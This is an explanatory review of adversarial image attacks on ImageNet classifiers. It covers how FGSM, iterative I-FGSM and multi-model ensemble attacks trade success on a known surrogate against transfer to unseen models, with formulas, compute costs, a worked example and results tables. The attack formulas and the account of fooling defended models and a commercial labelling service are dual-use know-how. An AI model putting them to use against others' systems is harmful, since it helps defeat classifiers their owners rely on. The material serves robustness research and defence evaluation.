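# White-box success and transferability in iterative adversarial attacks under limited compute

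## Known models, unseen models and the cost of an attack

An adversarial image is a picture that someone has altered slightly to make an image classifier label it wrongly. A person usually sees no difference, or a little grain. The classifier is a neural network that gives a picture a score for every label on a fixed list. In most research on the subject, the list comes from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories.

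An attacker needs a network on which to compute the alteration. The altered picture will often fool other networks too, including ones the attacker has never had access to, and researchers call this transfer. Transfer is unreliable, and an attack may fool the network it was computed on for practically every picture but a different network for only one picture in five. More computing raises the first success rate. Researchers have argued for about ten years over how it affects the second, and much of the answer depends on whether the attacker uses it for more rounds of adjustment to the picture or for more networks to adjust the picture against.

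### Many small changes

A digital picture is a grid of pixels, each with three values (red, green and blue) from 0 to 255, so a picture 299 pixels square contains 268,203 values. The attacker's changes to these values are called the perturbation. The perturbation limit, written ε (epsilon), is the most any one value may change. With the usual limit of ε = 16, a value of 100 may end up anywhere from 84 to 116. Mathematicians call this a max-norm or L∞ limit. It doesn't restrict how many values change, and typically nearly all of them do. In *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) tried limits as high as 128, then kept to 16 or less because people see changes of that size as faint noise, if they notice them at all.

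*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offers an explanation of why very small changes to an image can fool a classifier. The simplest classifier multiplies each of n pixel values by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker raises every value that has a positive weight by ε and lowers every value that has a negative weight by ε, the total rises by ε × m × n, where m is the average absolute value of the weights. The limit ε stays the same however large the image is, but n can run to hundreds of thousands, so many invisible changes can add up to a large change in the score. Random noise of the same strength has much less effect because its changes mostly cancel out. The paper argues that real networks, despite their many layers, behave linearly enough for the same attack to work on them.

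With a real network, the attacker uses the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's answer is, to find out which way to change each pixel value. The loss is usually cross-entropy, J(x, y) = −log p(y|x), where x is the picture, y is a label and p(y|x) is the probability the network gives that label. The network computes these probabilities from raw scores called logits, one per label. If it gives the correct label a probability of 90 percent, the loss is about 0.1; at 1 percent, it is about 4.6. Training reduces the loss by adjusting the network's weights, whereas an attacker changes only the pixels.

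The gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, written ∇ₓJ, lists how fast the loss would rise if each pixel value increased slightly. Backpropagation, a standard algorithm, computes the whole list with one forward and one backward pass through the network. That pair of passes, for one model and one picture, is called a gradient evaluation, and it is the natural unit for measuring the compute an attack uses.

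### Known and unseen models

Computing gradients by backpropagation requires the network's weights. A surrogate model is one that the attacker has full access to and computes gradients on. An unseen model is one that the attack is meant to fool without such access. Papers also use the terms "target", "victim", "black-box" or "hold-out" model. Some attacks on unseen models send them thousands of queries and analyze the responses, but a pure transfer attack sends them nothing until the image is finished.

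Two rates measure an attack's success. The white-box success rate is the share of adversarial images that fool the surrogate they were made on, and the transfer rate is the share that fool an unseen model. Papers differ in which images they include when calculating transfer. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) defines a fooling rate that includes only the images that already fool the surrogate. Suppose an attack produces 1,000 images, 500 fool the surrogate, and 200 of those (and no others) fool the unseen model. The fooling rate is then 40 percent, while the rate over all the images is 20 percent. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) divides by all the images, which is the more common practice. Its measure also counts errors the model would have made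 without an attack. One hardened model in its benchmark misclassifies about 40 percent of the images under both the weakest and the middling attacks, presumably because it mislabels many of the clean images anyway.

Transfer matters to anyone whose model an outsider might want to fool, and also to people who build defences. Many defences damage the gradient without moving the boundaries between the classes by much, a fault known as gradient masking. Attacks that compute gradients on the defended model then fail, so the defence looks sound even though the adversarial images still exist. Images computed on an undefended surrogate can then fool the defended model. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a set of recommendations for testers, therefore calls for a transfer test of every proposed defence.

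Anyone evaluating a defence should also compute adversarial images on the undefended version of the model, or on several models together, and test them on the defended model.

*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) points out that a transfer attack may fail only because the surrogate was too unlike the model under test, so passing such a test proves less than failing it. A good average can also mislead. In a 2017 contest where attackers could not inspect the defences, the winning defence gave 95 percent correct answers over all the attacks, but only 12 percent against the most damaging one (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, 2018).

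### One step or many

The oldest attack of the family is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, which Goodfellow and his co-authors introduced in 2014:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

Here x is the original picture, y is its correct label, x′ is the adversarial image, and sign( ) replaces each entry of the gradient with +1 if it is positive, −1 if it is negative and 0 if it is zero. With ε = 16, almost every value in the picture goes up or down by exactly 16. The limit applies to each value separately, so if the loss were a linear function of the pixels, changing every value by the full ε in the direction given by the sign of its gradient entry would raise the loss the most, regardless of the entry's size.

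For a deep network it isn't a straight line. The gradient at x gives the right direction at x, and 16 units away it may be out of date. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes FGSM as built for speed rather than for the best result. The repair that Kurakin and colleagues proposed in 2016 is to take a small step, compute the gradient again at the new place, and repeat:

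x₀ = x

xₜ₊₁ = Clip{ xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(xₜ, y)) }

This is iterative FGSM, or I-FGSM, also known as the basic iterative method (BIM). The picture after t updates is xₜ, the step size α is how far each value moves per update, and T is the total number of iterations. Clip pulls back any value that has strayed more than ε from the original or left the range from 0 to 255. If a value began at 100 and a step would take it to 117, clipping returns it to 116; a value that began at 250 can rise only to 255. Kurakin and his co-authors used α = 1, with 20 iterations when ε was 16. A later convention sets α = ε/T, which for ten iterations gives steps of 1.6, and a value then reaches the edge of its allowance only if every step goes the same way. (Whether such steps are too small became a dispute in the 2020s.)

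Both formulas push the picture away from its correct label and accept whatever wrong label comes up. An attack with that aim is untargeted. On ImageNet it can succeed rather cheaply, by turning one breed of sled dog into another. A targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives one particular wrong label, the target class, which the attacker has chosen beforehand. The change to the formulas is small: put the target class in place of the correct label, and go down the loss instead of up. For FGSM that means

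x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y_target))

and for I-FGSM

xₜ₊₁ = Clip{ xₜ − α · sign(∇ₓJ(xₜ, y_target)) }

Targeted attacks are much harder than untargeted ones. With 1,000 categories, an untargeted attack can succeed with any of 999 labels, but a targeted attack needs one specific label. This makes little difference on the surrogate, because the attacker can keep following the gradient until the target class ranks first, but it makes a large difference on unseen models. Wang and colleagues tested both kinds of attack using a method that shuffles and rotates blocks of the image before computing each gradient, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The untargeted version fooled the surrogate on 99.0 percent of images and an unseen network, VGG-16, on 96.8 percent. The targeted version fooled the surrogate on every image but VGG-16 on only 27.2 percent, even though it ran for 300 iterations and the untargeted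 version ran for ten.

### What the attacker pays for

An attacker who has several surrogates can use them together. In the version that Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, recommend, the attack averages the models' logits and follows the gradient of the combined loss, which means running every model forward and back in each iteration. It can also average gradients over several altered copies of the picture. Lin, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks*, for example, use five, with the pixel values divided by 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. The cost for each image is then

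gradient evaluations = K × T × N

where K is the ensemble size (the number of surrogates in each iteration), T the number of iterations and N the number of copies.

With one copy (N = 1), a budget of 80 evaluations covers eight models and ten iterations, or two models and 40 iterations. The winning team in the 2017 contest, which allowed 500 seconds for every 100 images, used the first split in its untargeted entry and the second in its targeted entry for small perturbation limits. The two entries had different goals, so they don't show which split is better. One model, 16 iterations and five copies would also use 80 evaluations.

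Attacks that use the same number of gradient evaluations can still differ in running time and memory. Iterations have to run one after another, since each starts from the image the last one produced. Models and copies within an iteration can run in parallel if there is enough memory, and memory use grows with the number of models held at once. *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured both time and memory for batches of 1,000 images. At 40 evaluations per image, four networks of the ResNet family took 1.8 minutes and 7.3 gigabytes, while four from the heavier DPN family took 6.4 minutes and 21.9 gigabytes. In another experiment, the attack drew its models afresh in each iteration from a pool of 20 (S = 20). Going from two models per iteration to four raised the time from 4.2 minutes to 5.9 and the memory from about 10 gigabytes to 14, although the formula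 gives twice as much computation. The formula includes gradient work but not overheads, so it is a good guide to how an attack scales but a poor guide to its running time.

The number of copies, N, is the easiest part of the computation to overlook. Among the methods that Yang and colleagues tested, a plain momentum attack on four models for ten iterations needs 40 evaluations per image, while one that averages over 20 copies needs 800, though both are "ten-iteration attacks on four models". Wang and his co-authors ask researchers to report computation explicitly, and a comparison that leaves out N is hard to interpret. Some computation also falls outside the formula. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention* (2025) reports that one rival method first had to train four special surrogates, at roughly 70 hours each.

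### Fitting a picture to a model

"Underfitting" and "overfitting" are terms from the training of networks. A network underfits if it does badly even on its training examples, and overfits if it does well on them but badly on new ones. Dong and colleagues applied the terms to attacks, and Lin and colleagues spelled out the correspondence. An attack adjusts a picture's pixel values as training adjusts a network's weights. The surrogates correspond to the training data, and the unseen models correspond to the test data.

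An attack underfits when it fails to exploit even the surrogate. In Dong's account, FGSM underfits because it relies on a linear approximation over too long a distance. An attack overfits when it exploits features that only the surrogate has. Dong's team suspected I-FGSM of this, because it greedily follows the gradient to a peak of the surrogate's loss that other models don't share. Taken literally, the analogy with training makes overfitting look almost inevitable, since an attack on a single surrogate adjusts a quarter of a million numbers to fit one training example, with only the perturbation limit to restrain it. The analogy also suggests remedies, chiefly more training data, which here means more surrogates, or altered copies of the picture as an approximation that takes less computation. But the analogy is loose, because training examples normally come from the same source as the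 test examples, whereas an attacker's few surrogates may all share one design and the unseen model may have a very different one.

In the benchmark by Wang and his co-authors, I-FGSM fooled the surrogate far more often than FGSM did but transferred less well. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, FGSM fooled it on 49.2 percent of images and the unseen VGG-16 on 54.6 percent. Ten iterations of I-FGSM raised the rate on the surrogate to 99.6 percent but lowered it on VGG-16 to 36.5 percent. The published averages, 30.3 percent for FGSM and 27.7 percent for I-FGSM, understate the difference in transfer because they include the surrogate. Over the twelve other models and defences, the averages are 28.7 and 21.7 percent.

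## 2014 to 2016: more iterations fool the known model and transfer less

Transfer was among the first things researchers noticed about adversarial images. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) reported that a fairly large share of the images computed on one network also fooled networks that had a different number of layers, started from different weights or were trained on an entirely separate set of images. Adversarial images were therefore "not just the results of overfitting to a particular model". The paper computed them with L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimization algorithm, which was slow.

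Speed mattered because Goodfellow and colleagues wanted to train networks on adversarial images, hoping to make the networks more resistant to them. This method, called adversarial training, needs new adversarial images at every training step because the network keeps changing. FGSM produces each image with a single gradient evaluation. Goodfellow and colleagues also used it to test their theory that networks behave almost linearly.

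### The linear approximation

Write g for the gradient of the loss at the original picture x, and η (eta) for the perturbation. Close to x,

J(x + η) ≈ J(x) + η₁g₁ + η₂g₂ + … + ηₙgₙ

FGSM makes every term as large as the limit allows, so the predicted rise in the loss is ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient entries.

The prediction is exact if the gradient is the same everywhere within the perturbation limit. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) notes that FGSM is then sure to find the best perturbation. FGSM also finds the best perturbation for logistic regression, the simplest two-class model, because the signs of that model's gradient never change. Goodfellow's team trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6 percent of clean images and 99 percent of FGSM images with ε at a quarter of the brightness range. With all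 ten digits and the same ε, the error rate on FGSM images was 99.9 percent for a one-layer classifier and 89.4 percent for a deeper network.

The linear view also offered an explanation of transfer. A perturbation raises an unseen model's loss if its dot product with that model's gradient is positive, even if the two aren't closely aligned. Networks trained for the same task might well learn weights similar enough for this to happen. To check, Goodfellow and colleagues gave images that fooled the deep network to two shallow classifiers, one linear and one markedly non-linear. When the linear classifier also misclassified an image, it gave the same wrong label as the deep network 84.6 percent of the time. For the non-linear classifier, the figure was 54.3 percent.

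If the loss were linear, every new gradient would have the same signs as the first, and an iterative attack would end at the same image FGSM reaches in one step. So when one-step and iterative attacks both use the full perturbation limit, any difference between their results, on the surrogate or on unseen models, must come from the curvature of the loss.

### Where one step misses

The curvature is large on ImageNet networks. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) measured it indirectly in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* by attacking Inception v3, a Google image classifier that labels 78 percent of clean pictures correctly. Their one-step attack moved each picture toward the least likely class, the label to which the network gives the lowest probability on the clean picture. It cut accuracy to 30.8 percent at ε = 2 and 29.5 percent at ε = 16, so a step eight times as long lowered accuracy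 by only another 1.3 points. An iterative attack with the same aim cut accuracy to 23.3 percent at ε = 2 and 0.7 percent at ε = 16, which shows that the larger limit contained many more adversarial images that the single step missed.

In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) compared one-step and iterative perturbations. On Inception v3, the one-step attack reached on average only about 19 percent of the iterative attack's loss. The cosine similarity between the two perturbations, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, averaged 0.13. If both attacks had moved every pixel value by the full amount, this would mean they moved about 57 percent of the values in the same direction, compared with 50 percent by chance. Adding a second gradient evaluation to the one-step attack raised the network's error rate from 69.6 to 86.3 percent.

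A single step does worst when the attacker wants a particular label, because the first gradient is good enough for getting away from the correct label but a poor guide to a chosen one. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* tested FGSM generously, trying different values of ε for each image and counting a success if any of them worked. FGSM succeeded on every image when any wrong label would do, but on only 2 percent when it had to produce a randomly chosen target class. The iterative version succeeded on 99 percent in the same targeted test.

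*Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) likewise observed that the gradient direction "changes dramatically" as the distortion grows. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found networks significantly more non-linear along the FGSM direction than along random directions, and took this as a refutation of the linear explanation. That seems right about the explanation's literal premise, but FGSM still fools these networks on most pictures, so the linear approximation must be partly accurate.

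### A worked example with two coordinates

An invented example with two coordinates instead of 268,203 shows how curvature can help an attack on the surrogate and hurt its transfer. The coordinates a and b start at 0, and each may move by at most 1 in either direction. The losses are

surrogate: a + 0.5b − 1.5ab

unseen model: a + 0.5b

and a point fools a model if it brings that model's loss above 1.

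At the starting point, both models have the gradient (1, 0.5). Both entries are positive, so FGSM moves to (1, 1), where the linear approximation gives a loss of 1.5. The unseen model is linear, so its loss is exactly 1.5 and the attack fools it. On the surrogate, the term −1.5ab subtracts 1.5, which returns the loss to its starting value of 0. A shorter step in the same direction would also fail, because the surrogate's loss peaks at 0.375 halfway along.

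The iterative attack recomputes the surrogate's gradient, (1 − 1.5b, 0.5 − 1.5a), at each new point. With a step size of 0.25, the attack proceeds as follows.

| Step | Gradient before the step | Point after the step | Surrogate's loss | Unseen model's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0.5) | (0.25, 0.25) | 0.281 | 0.375 |
| 2 | (0.625, 0.125) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.375 | 0.75 |
| 3 | (0.25, −0.25) | (0.75, 0.25) | 0.594 | 0.875 |
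| 4 | (0.625, −0.625) | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | (1, −1) | (1, −0.25) | 1.25 | 0.875 |
| 6 | (1.375, −1) | (1, −0.5) | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 7 | (1.75, −1) | (1, −0.75) | 1.75 | 0.625 |
| 8 | (2.125, −1) | (1, −1) | 2 | 0.5 |

The first two steps follow the FGSM path. By the third, a has grown enough to make the second gradient entry negative, so b starts to decrease. The first four steps raise both models' losses. During the last four, clipping holds a at 1 and only b changes, which raises the surrogate's loss but lowers the unseen model's. The final input easily fools the surrogate but does not fool the unseen model. Further steps would change nothing, because the gradient at (1, −1) still points into the corner.

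That corner is the highest point of the surrogate's loss in the permitted square, yet the attack that reaches it still doesn't transfer. The "poor local maxima" that Dong and colleagues blamed for overfitting therefore can't explain this failure, and better optimization on the surrogate can't fix it.

The example is exaggerated. Its one-step attack fails on the surrogate and succeeds on the unseen model, but real one-step attacks usually do better on the model they were computed on. The ResNet-50 and VGG-16 figures in the previous section are an exception. In Dong's tests, FGSM images computed on Inception v3 fooled it 72.3 percent of the time and fooled each of six other networks at most 28.2 percent of the time. The two models in the example also have identical gradients at the start, but Liu and colleagues found the gradients of different ImageNet networks to be almost perpendicular.

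### The transfer measurements

A fairly short part of *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, a paper mostly about adversarial training, provided the evidence that shaped opinion. Kurakin and colleagues used four networks: two copies of Inception v3 with different random starting weights, a third Inception v3 with a different activation function (the non-linear operation between layers), and the newer Inception v4. They computed adversarial versions of 1,000 images on each network and tested them on the other three.

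"Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale" compared FGSM with I-FGSM and the iterative attack toward the least likely class. The two iterative attacks used the step size and number of iterations from "Adversarial Examples in the Physical World". In the transfer tests, any wrong label from the unseen model counted as a success for all three attacks.

The table gives averages over the four surrogates, or over the 12 pairs of surrogate and unseen model, at ε = 16. The filtered rate, like the fooling rate in the previous section, covers only images that fooled the surrogate. The other columns cover all 1,000 images. A top-5 error means the correct label is not among the network's five highest-ranked labels.

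| Attack | Error on surrogate | Filtered transfer rate | Error on unseen models | Top-5 error on unseen models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 66% | 54% | 51% | 26% |
| I-FGSM | 76% | 39% | 46% | 17% |
| Iterative, least likely class | over 99% | 12% | 31% | 11% |

Attacks that did better on the surrogate did worse on other models. The authors suggested that there might be an "inverse relationship" between success on the surrogate and transferability. They offered one possible explanation, that "iterative methods tend to overfit to specific network parameters", but said they hadn't studied it further.

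The filtered rates overstate the contrast. FGSM fooled the surrogate on only about two thirds of the images, presumably the easier ones, which other networks would also be more likely to get wrong. The least-likely-class attack fooled the surrogate on nearly all of them, so its transfer rate includes the hard images. Without the filter, FGSM leads I-FGSM by only about five points. The top-5 errors still show a clear gap, and the least-likely-class attack does badly on every measure. Inception v3 gets about 22 percent of clean images wrong, so most of the 31 percent error rate under that attack would have occurred anyway.

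The least-likely-class attack also differs from FGSM in both its number of iterations and its target. Tramèr and colleagues supply the missing comparison, a one-step attack toward the least likely class at the same ε. It produced error rates of 39 percent from Inception v3 to Inception v4 and 44 percent in the other direction, compared with 27 and 30 percent for the iterative version. For attacks that push away from the correct label, going from one step to 20 lowered the error rates only from 45 to 42 percent and from 47 to 43 percent. The two teams used different samples of images, so the exact differences don't mean much, but iteration seems to have reduced transfer more when the attack targeted a specific class.

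I-FGSM's 76 percent success rate on the surrogate is strangely low. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*, used ε = 15 with the same step size and rule for the number of iterations, and their I-FGSM fooled Inception v3 on 99.9 percent of images. Something in the 2016 set-up probably lowered the rate. Their transfer data are also cleaner, because they kept only images that every network labeled correctly before the attack and did not filter afterwards. FGSM images computed on Inception v3 fooled Inception v4 23.5 percent of the time, compared with 14.8 percent for I-FGSM images. On a 152-layer ResNet, the rates were 21.7 and 8.9 percent. So with small steps and about 20 iterations, I-FGSM does transfer less than FGSM.

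### Overfitting as the explanation

A few months earlier, in their paper on the physical world, Kurakin and the same two colleagues had seen a similar effect when they printed adversarial images, photographed them with a phone and gave the photographs to the network they had attacked. Among images that had fooled the network with at least 80 percent confidence, at ε = 16, photographing restored the correct label for 5 percent of the FGSM images, 60 percent of the I-FGSM images and 88 percent of those aimed at the least likely class. For images chosen at random, the figures were about 13, 40 and 72 percent. The iterative images that had fooled the network confidently were therefore more fragile than iterative images chosen at random, which Kurakin and colleagues attributed to "subtle co-adaptations" of pixel values. This is essentially the overfitting explanation, though they didn't call it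 that, and their experiment changed the image rather than the network.

By the end of 2016, the common view was that iterative attacks were the better choice against a known model and one-step attacks against an unseen one. The abstract of *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* calls single-step attacks "the best for mounting black-box attacks". Dong's team and later Xie and colleagues gave what became the standard explanation, that one-step attacks underfit and iterative attacks overfit.

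Adversarial training on one-step images had made Inception v3 resistant to one-step attacks but not to iterative ones. Kurakin and colleagues reasoned that an attacker without access to the network would have trouble fooling it, because iterative images transferred poorly. Tramèr and colleagues showed that this was wrong and that much of the apparent resistance was gradient masking. One-step images computed on the defended network gave it an error rate of 26.6 percent, while one-step images computed on three undefended networks gave it 35 to 36 percent.

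The same paper also reports a single-step result that fits the inverse relationship. When the attack uses half of its perturbation limit on a random step before computing its one gradient, the error rate on standard Inception v3 rises from 69.6 to 80.0 percent, but transfer gets worse. Overfitting could explain the worse transfer, but so could the simpler fact that half the perturbation is now noise.

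Contrary evidence appeared the same month as *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, when Liu and colleagues compared a one-step attack with a 100-iteration attack at nearly the same overall distortion, a root-mean-square change of about 23 per pixel value. Averaged over 20 pairs of networks, the one-step images fooled the unseen model 82 percent of the time and the iterative images 80 percent, a negligible difference with only 100 pictures. Kurakin's team had given their attacks the same limit ε, but their distortion could still differ because an iterative attack whose steps change direction leaves many values short of the limit. Some of the transfer they attributed to taking a single step may have come from changing the picture more.

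Few people pursued that possibility at the time, and the overfitting explanation guided the design of new attacks for years, starting with the momentum method of 2017. In *Investigating Top-k White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2022) disputed the inverse relationship, which they called a "popular belief", and reported that more iterations at a fixed step size improve transfer. *The Power of Decaying Steps* (2026) still reports overfitting in I-FGSM.

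## 2016: target classes that do not transfer, and the first ensemble attacks

Liu and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether an attacker can choose which wrong label an unseen ImageNet network gives. The finding that one step and 100 iterations transfer about equally well was a side result. Attacking one surrogate almost never made the unseen network give the chosen label, but attacking four together, a method the team introduced, did so on as many as 46 percent of images.

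### Five networks and 100 pictures

The five networks were VGG-16, a plain stack of 16 layers; GoogLeNet, a predecessor of Inception v3; and three ResNets with 50, 101 and 152 layers. Liu's team used 100 pictures that all five networks labeled correctly. For the targeted attacks, they picked each target class by hand to be far in meaning from the correct label. For example, the target for a dogsled was a rosehip, and for a pug it was a sea lion.

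They scored targeted attacks by the matching rate, the share of images computed on one network that another network classifies as the target class. This is the transfer rate of a targeted attack.

Their main attack maximizes log(1 − p(y|x′)) when any wrong label will do, and minimizes −log p(t|x′) when the label must be the target class t. It ran for 100 iterations of Adam, an optimizer normally used to train networks. The attack had no fixed perturbation limit, so distortion was controlled indirectly through Adam's learning rate, which roughly sets how far each pixel value moves per iteration. At a learning rate of 4, the root-mean-square change per value was about 23. The later standard of ε = 16 limits that measure to at most 16, so these images were noisier and their transfer rates are not directly comparable with later ones.

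Each surrogate classified all of its targeted images as their target classes. The other networks did so for 0 to 4 percent of the images, with an average of 1.6 percent over the 20 pairs. Counting a target class anywhere in the top five raised that average only to about 4 percent. The untargeted attack, with the same surrogates, pictures and number of iterations and nearly the same distortion, fooled the other networks on 61 to 95 percent of the images.

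The one-step attack in the comparison moved along the gradient itself instead of its signs. FGSM, which uses the signs, did worse at the same distortion. Its average untargeted transfer rate was about 74 percent, compared with 80 for the iterative attack. So on these networks, the one-step attack that Kurakin's team had recommended for unseen models was the weakest of the three. A one-step targeted attack failed even on its own surrogate, which predicted the target class about 1 percent of the time.

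More distortion didn't help the target class transfer. When Liu's team raised the learning rate until the root-mean-square distortion reached about 31, the average matching rate was 1.5 percent, and the top-five rate stayed at about 4 percent. Untargeted transfer, however, depended heavily on distortion. At a learning rate of 0.125, the distortion was only 1.2 to 1.6. Every image still fooled its surrogate, but the other networks mislabeled only about 8 percent of them.

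Some of that dependence is unrelated to transfer, since any network makes more mistakes on a noisier picture. As a control, the team added random Gaussian noise with a root-mean-square strength of about 23.6 to the pictures. The five networks then mislabeled between 14 and 33 percent of them, or 23 percent on average, so noise could account for more than a quarter of the untargeted success. The noise never produced the target class on any of the five networks, which makes a targeted attack a much cleaner test of whether two networks share a weakness. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, make the same objection to the current habit of testing untargeted attacks at ε = 16. They recommend testing at ε = 4, or with target classes at ε = 16. Using target classes at ε = 4 is too strict to be useful, because most attacks then transfer almost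 0 percent of the time.

### Attacking four networks to fool a fifth

Liu's team guessed that an image that fools several networks is more likely to fool another one. Their ensemble attack therefore computes a single image against four networks and tests it on the fifth. The targeted version minimizes

−log( ¼ · [p₁(t|x′) + p₂(t|x′) + p₃(t|x′) + p₄(t|x′)] )

where pᵢ is the probability that surrogate i gives the target class. (Averaging probabilities is one of several ways to combine the models, and Dong's team compared them a year later.) In each iteration the attack computes an Adam update for each network and adds all four to the image. With 100 iterations, that makes 400 gradient evaluations per image, compared with 100 for a single surrogate.

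In the table, each network in turn is the unseen one. The targeted images all have a distortion of about 30 or 31. The first column of results gives the best result from any of the four possible single surrogates.

| Unseen network | One surrogate: target class | Four surrogates: target class | Four surrogates: target class in top five | Four surrogates: any wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 5% | 38% | 87% | 100% |
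| ResNet-101 | 2% | 43% | 88% | 99% |
| ResNet-50 | 2% | 46% | 86% | 98% |
| VGG-16 | 2% | 24% | 51% | 94% |
| GoogLeNet | 1% | 11% | 32% | 95% |

Distortion can't explain the gain, because the single-surrogate images were as distorted. Similarity between architectures probably explains part of it. Each ResNet had two other ResNets among its surrogates, whereas VGG-16 and GoogLeNet had no closely related surrogates, and attacks on them reached the target class much less often. But a single ResNet surrogate gave matching rates of at most 5 percent on another ResNet, so one similar surrogate wasn't enough.

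The fourfold computation is a possible confounder too. Liu's team reported that the loss had converged after 100 iterations, so another 300 iterations of the same attack on one network would probably have changed little. (Attacks from 2021 onwards, with other losses and hundreds of iterations, did get target classes to transfer from a single surrogate.)

The ensemble attack succeeded less often on its own surrogates than the single-surrogate attack did. The surrogates in the ensemble classified 63 to 99 percent of the images as the target class, 81 percent on average, compared with 97 percent or more for a single surrogate. In the training analogy, fitting four surrogates is harder than fitting one but generalizes better.

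In Liu's untargeted results, 100 iterations transferred no better than one step when the attack used one surrogate. With four surrogates and a distortion of about 17, the one-step images fooled the fifth network 79 percent of the time and the iterative images 97 percent. The test used only 100 pictures, but the 18-point gap is hard to attribute to chance because all five unseen networks show a gap in the same direction. Although the two attacks differ in more than the number of steps, whether iterations help transfer seems to depend on how many surrogates the attack uses.

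The team also submitted images to Clarifai, a commercial image-labeling service whose model, training data and list of labels they didn't know. Clarifai returned labels close in meaning to the target class for 18 percent of the targeted images computed on four networks, compared with 2 percent of those computed on VGG-16 alone. For an image of a dogsled with the target class "rosehip", it returned "cherry", "branch" and "fruit". The researchers used their own judgment to decide which labels were close enough to count.

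### Gradients and boundaries

To find out why images transfer, Liu's team first compared the networks' gradients on the same pictures. The average cosine between two networks' gradients was between 0.01 and 0.04, with the highest values between ResNets. The gradients were almost perpendicular, but they agreed slightly, and more than chance would produce. A picture 224 pixels square has 150,528 values, and two random directions in a space with that many dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.003, as often negative as positive.

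For a very small step, the cosine between the surrogate's gradient and the unseen network's gradient gives the share of the effect that carries over. A step along the surrogate's gradient raises the unseen network's loss by only 1 to 4 percent as much as an equally long step along the unseen network's own gradient. This is consistent with the fact that fooling an unseen network takes much more distortion than fooling the surrogate, but it fits poorly with Goodfellow and colleagues' suggestion that networks trained on the same task all resemble one linear classifier.

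*Minimal Cascade Gradient Smoothing for Fast Transferable Preemptive Adversarial Defense* (2024) also describes the gradients of ordinary networks as largely perpendicular to one another, while those of adversarially trained networks point in similar directions. *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay* (2023) tracked the cosine similarity between the surrogate's gradient and the unseen model's during I-FGSM attacks, and found that the two may diverge further after the first few iterations. If so, the later iterations of an attack on one surrogate contribute less to transfer than the early ones.

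An untargeted transfer rate of 80 percent seems surprising when the networks' gradients are nearly perpendicular. Liu's team found a partial explanation in the decision boundaries, the surfaces where a network's answer changes from one label to another. They started with a picture of an anemone fish and varied it along two perpendicular directions, one along VGG-16's gradient and one random. Each point on the resulting plane is a slightly different image, and they recorded the label each network gave it.

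In all five networks, the region with the correct label surrounded the original image, and the five regions had nearly the same boundaries. Each region was narrower along VGG-16's gradient than along the random direction, even for the other four networks. An image pushed well past VGG-16's boundary along that gradient has usually crossed the other networks' boundaries too.

VGG-16 also had a small hole in its central region, a patch near the original picture where its answer was wrong, and the other networks did not. An attack that ends in such a patch has overfitted to one model and fools only that model, which would explain why the images with a distortion below 2 transferred so badly. This evidence comes from one hole in one plane for one picture, so it doesn't show how common such holes are.

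Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, measured the distances between models' decision boundaries on two smaller tasks, handwritten digits and malware detection. For two neural networks trained on digits, the average picture was 1.64 units from the first network's boundary in the adversarial direction, and the second network's boundary was only 0.32 units from the first. Moving a fifth further than needed to cross the first boundary was enough, on average, to cross both. The experiments counted any wrong label as a success, so they support the claim that networks agree about where the correct class ends, but don't test whether they agree on which wrong label follows.

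### Leaving a class and entering another

The unseen model gives the adversarial image a logit z_j for each class j. An untargeted attack succeeds if z_j > z_y for at least one class j other than the true class y, whereas an attack targeting class t succeeds only if z_t > z_j for all 999 other classes.

Suppose an unseen model gives a picture of a pug the logits 12 for "pug", 10 for "bulldog" and 0 for "sea lion". On the surrogate, the attack lowers "pug" by 10 and raises "sea lion" by 20, and a fraction s of both effects carries over. The unseen model's logits are then 12 − 10s for "pug", 10 for "bulldog" and 20s for "sea lion". The untargeted attack succeeds once s exceeds 0.2, because "pug" falls below "bulldog". The targeted attack succeeds only once s exceeds 0.5, when "sea lion" passes "bulldog", and between those two values the model predicts "bulldog".

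The example assumes that another class scores close to the correct one, which is usually true. *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* (2021) examined 115,695 adversarial images and found that about 60 percent received a label that was among the model's top three for the clean image, and about 70 percent received one among its top five. Liu's hand-picked targets, by contrast, started far down the model's ranking.

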